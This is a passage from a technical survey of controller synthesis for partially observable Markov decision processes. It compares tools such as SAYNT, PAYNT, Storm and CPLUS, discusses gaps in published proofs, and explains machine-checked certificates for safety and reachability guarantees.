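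The gains were larger on a task built to be hard for both methods, where the aim is to reach a target in as few steps as possible. Storm alone found a controller that needs 18,870 steps on average, and PAYNT alone found one that needs 8,223. SAYNT found one that needs 4,805, which is the optimum.

Each number in the table is a lower bound on what the best policy can achieve. On Refuel-20, SAYNT found a controller twelve times as good as PAYNT's, whose result alone could have made the task look nearly hopeless. The best possible controller could still be much better than SAYNT's, because the known upper bound was 0.99.

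### Learning a controller from a planner's choices

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, use a sampling planner to generate the proposals. Their program, CPLUS, adapts L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata from queries. It works as follows:

1. Query DESPOT, a sampling planner, for the best action after each of a few short histories, and store the results in a table.
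2. Merge histories into one memory node if the planner's choices after them agree on every continuation in the table. This produces a finite-state controller.
3. Have Storm calculate the controller's probability of staying safe. If it is above the threshold, return the controller.
4. Otherwise, take Storm's counterexample and look for a point where the planner would have acted differently from the controller. Add that case to the table and go back to step 2. If there is no such point, report failure.

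In the two-door example, suppose the planner waits until one side leads by two, but the first table produces controller A. The counterexample contains the history "left, right, right", after which controller A opens the right door, whereas the planner would listen again. Adding this case forces the program to separate histories that it had merged.

In the paper's example, a robot on a small grid has to stay safe with probability above 0.7. Each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it is. The first controller always moves right, which takes the robot off the grid within four moves with probability 0.66. After one counterexample, the program finds a four-node controller that moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. This controller meets the requirement, keeping the robot safe with probability 0.729.

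Chakraborty and colleagues prove that any controller the program returns meets the threshold. They also prove that the program eventually returns one if the planner's own policy exceeds the threshold by at least a small margin and a finite-state controller can represent that policy. Even on simple tasks, a finite-state controller can be unable to represent the policy. Suppose the sensor at the two doors is right 85% of the time in L but 70% of the time in R, and the planner opens a door once it is 95% confident. The evidence from "left" and "right" answers then never cancels exactly, so the planner distinguishes infinitely many beliefs. The program may still finish, because a simpler controller may pass the check.

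DESPOT maximises a discounted reward, and the experiments use a discount factor of 0.95, which gives late crashes very little weight. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how large the resulting error is on each task. The error can make the search fail, but it can't make the check accept an unsafe controller.

### Does a finite controller always suffice?

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy stays safe forever with probability greater than $\alpha$, some finite-state controller does too, so the search does not need to include policies with infinite memory. In principle, a program could therefore list all finite-state controllers in order of size and check each one. It would eventually find a suitable controller if one exists, but otherwise it would run forever. While the program is still running, an observer cannot tell whether such a controller exists.

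The published proof has a gap. It relies on the lemma that if an agent stays safe forever, then with probability one it reaches a belief from which some policy is certain to be safe. But suppose the hidden state is L or R, and the agent must press one of two buttons at every step. The left button is harmless in L but explodes half the time in R, and the right button does the reverse. An agent that always presses left survives forever with probability 1/2, but it can never rule out R, and no policy is certain to be safe while both states remain possible.

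The theorem is still true, because the earlier argument about refuges proves it without this lemma. That argument requires only that the agent reach a belief that assigns nearly all probability to one refuge.

### How CPLUS compared with other tools

Chakraborty and colleagues gave each tool 600 seconds. In the "cards" tasks, one card is missing from a small deck or appears twice, and the agent draws cards until it can guess which one. CPLUS can't handle goals without a deadline, so on the hallway tasks the agent had to arrive within 100 steps. This is on the safe side, because arriving within 100 steps also counts as arriving eventually. The table shows a selection of the results, with DESPOT as the planner:

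| Task | States | Threshold | CPLUS | PAYNT | Value found by Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 50 steps right | 154 | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | none found | 1.00 in 1 s |
| Cards, one of 5 missing | 306 | 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | none found | 0.85 in 8 s |
| Cards, one of 4 doubled | 197 | 0.5 | 356 nodes, 225 s | none found | 0.56 in under 1 s |
| Cards, one of 5 doubled | 356 | 0.5 | none found | none found | 0.51 in 93 s |
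| Refuel | 270 | 0.5 | 3 nodes, 5 s | 1 node, under 1 s | 0.72 in 289 s |

On random grids where the robot only had to avoid holes, by contrast, PAYNT found a controller for 39 of the 40 combinations of grid and threshold, usually in about a hundredth of a second, and CPLUS found one for 28. Storm explored millions of beliefs, but its lower bound on the safety probability was 0 on every grid size, which is valid but useless. Exploring more beliefs didn't help because the policies Storm used at its cut-offs weren't safe over an unlimited time.

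PAYNT or Storm also met every threshold that CPLUS met, so these results don't show that CPLUS extends the range of solvable problems. CPLUS did do better than PAYNT on tasks that need controllers with dozens of nodes, and its controllers can be much smaller than Storm's. On the four-card task with a doubled card, for example, Storm explored 2,526 beliefs, while CPLUS produced a controller with 108 nodes when it used Storm's policy in place of DESPOT's. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using CPLUS alongside the other tools.

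A failed search does not prove that no better policy exists. In the five-card task with a doubled card, two tools found no policy with a success probability above 0.5 in ten minutes, but one with a probability of 0.51 exists.

### Which steps carry the proof for goals that recur?

Some tasks never end, such as visiting a charging station again and again while avoiding traps. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for specifying them. A program can translate a formula into an automaton that tracks progress, then add the automaton's current state to the POMDP's state. The task is then to visit certain "accepting" states infinitely often.

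Zhou and colleagues built their planner for these tasks. It switches to a proved policy once enough of its belief lies on a winning support. Two of its steps only prune the search. The planner first finds the loops in which an agent that sees the state could satisfy the formula forever, and ignores every support that contains no state from such a loop. A Monte Carlo search then looks for promising actions. If either step misses something, the agent may have a lower probability of success, but the omission does not lead to a false claim. The pruning can save a lot of time. On one rock-collecting task, finding the winning supports took 0.2 seconds for 2,352 states.

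The proof depends on the test used to label supports as winning. For each loop of supports, the program pairs every support with each state it contains and checks that every pair can keep reaching accepting states. This is the right test because it catches cases like the silent R, where one possible state never produces the helpful observation.

However, the algorithm unsoundly skips the test if the loop contains a support made up entirely of accepting states. Suppose the task is to be in L infinitely often. Listening returns "left" half the time in L but always returns silence in R. The agent can also nudge the world, which may move it from L to R but never back. A nudge can change the support from {L} to {L,R}, and hearing "left" changes it back, so the two supports form a loop. Because {L} contains only an accepting state, the algorithm marks both supports as winning. But if the true state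 is R, the agent never visits L again. Running the full test on every loop would fix this.

The final number also needs an exact calculation. In a printed run of the toy example, 792 of 1,000 particles lie in the winning state, while the exact belief assigns that state probability 0.8. This sample's estimate is low, but another sample could give 0.81, which would be a false bound. Applying Bayes' rule to the agent's actual history gives the exact figure.

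### Certificates

An exact check can still accept a bad controller if the program that performs it has a bug, a rounding error or an unsound stopping rule. A certificate is a small set of numbers that a much simpler program can use to confirm the result, which reduces the amount of software one has to trust.

For controller B in state L, the certificate could consist of three crash risks: 0.005 when left is one answer ahead, 0.031 when the answers are level, and 0.177 when right is one ahead. The checker only has to confirm that one more step never raises these numbers:

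$$0.15\cdot0.031\le0.005$$

$$0.85\cdot0.005+0.15\cdot0.177\le0.031$$

$$0.85\cdot0.031+0.15\cdot1\le0.177$$

All three hold, so the risk from the start is at most 3.1%. The check doesn't require solving any equations or knowing how anyone found the numbers.

A lower bound on the chance of reaching a goal needs an additional check. In the earlier example of the dead microphone, a false success probability of 1 would pass the corresponding test. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* therefore gives each state a rank, which is an upper limit on the state's distance to the goal along the actions that justify the claimed values. Listening to a dead microphone never brings the agent closer to the goal, so the false claim has no valid ranks. Lower bounds on the probability of avoiding harm don't need ranks.

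The paper adds certificates to Storm and proves a separate checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. With a 15-minute limit, two methods between them solved and certified 396 of 447 test cases. Standard interval iteration in floating-point arithmetic produced many invalid certificates, and rounding in the safe direction reduced their number. Producing a certificate typically took up to four times as long as solving the problem without one. The checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. It also helped find bugs in the code added to Storm.

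The proof of the checker doesn't cover the code that translates a model description into states and transitions. If that code drops a transition, the certificate still proves a true statement, but about a model that lacks that transition.

### What the checker has to finish

A time limit on the search doesn't affect the guarantee, but the check has to run to the end. Suppose someone claims that controller B never crashes when started in state L, and offers the numbers 0, 0 and 0.15 as a certificate. The first and third inequalities hold, but the second fails because $0.15\cdot0.15$ is greater than 0. A checker that stopped after two of the three tests could have missed this failure. If a check times out, the program has to reject the controller.

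The check also covers only runs in which the agent follows the controller exactly. Controller B has a crash risk of 3%, but a learning agent that takes over after the first answer and immediately opens a door crashes with probability 15%. A shield would cover the learning agent, but building one requires a region of winning supports instead of a single verified policy.
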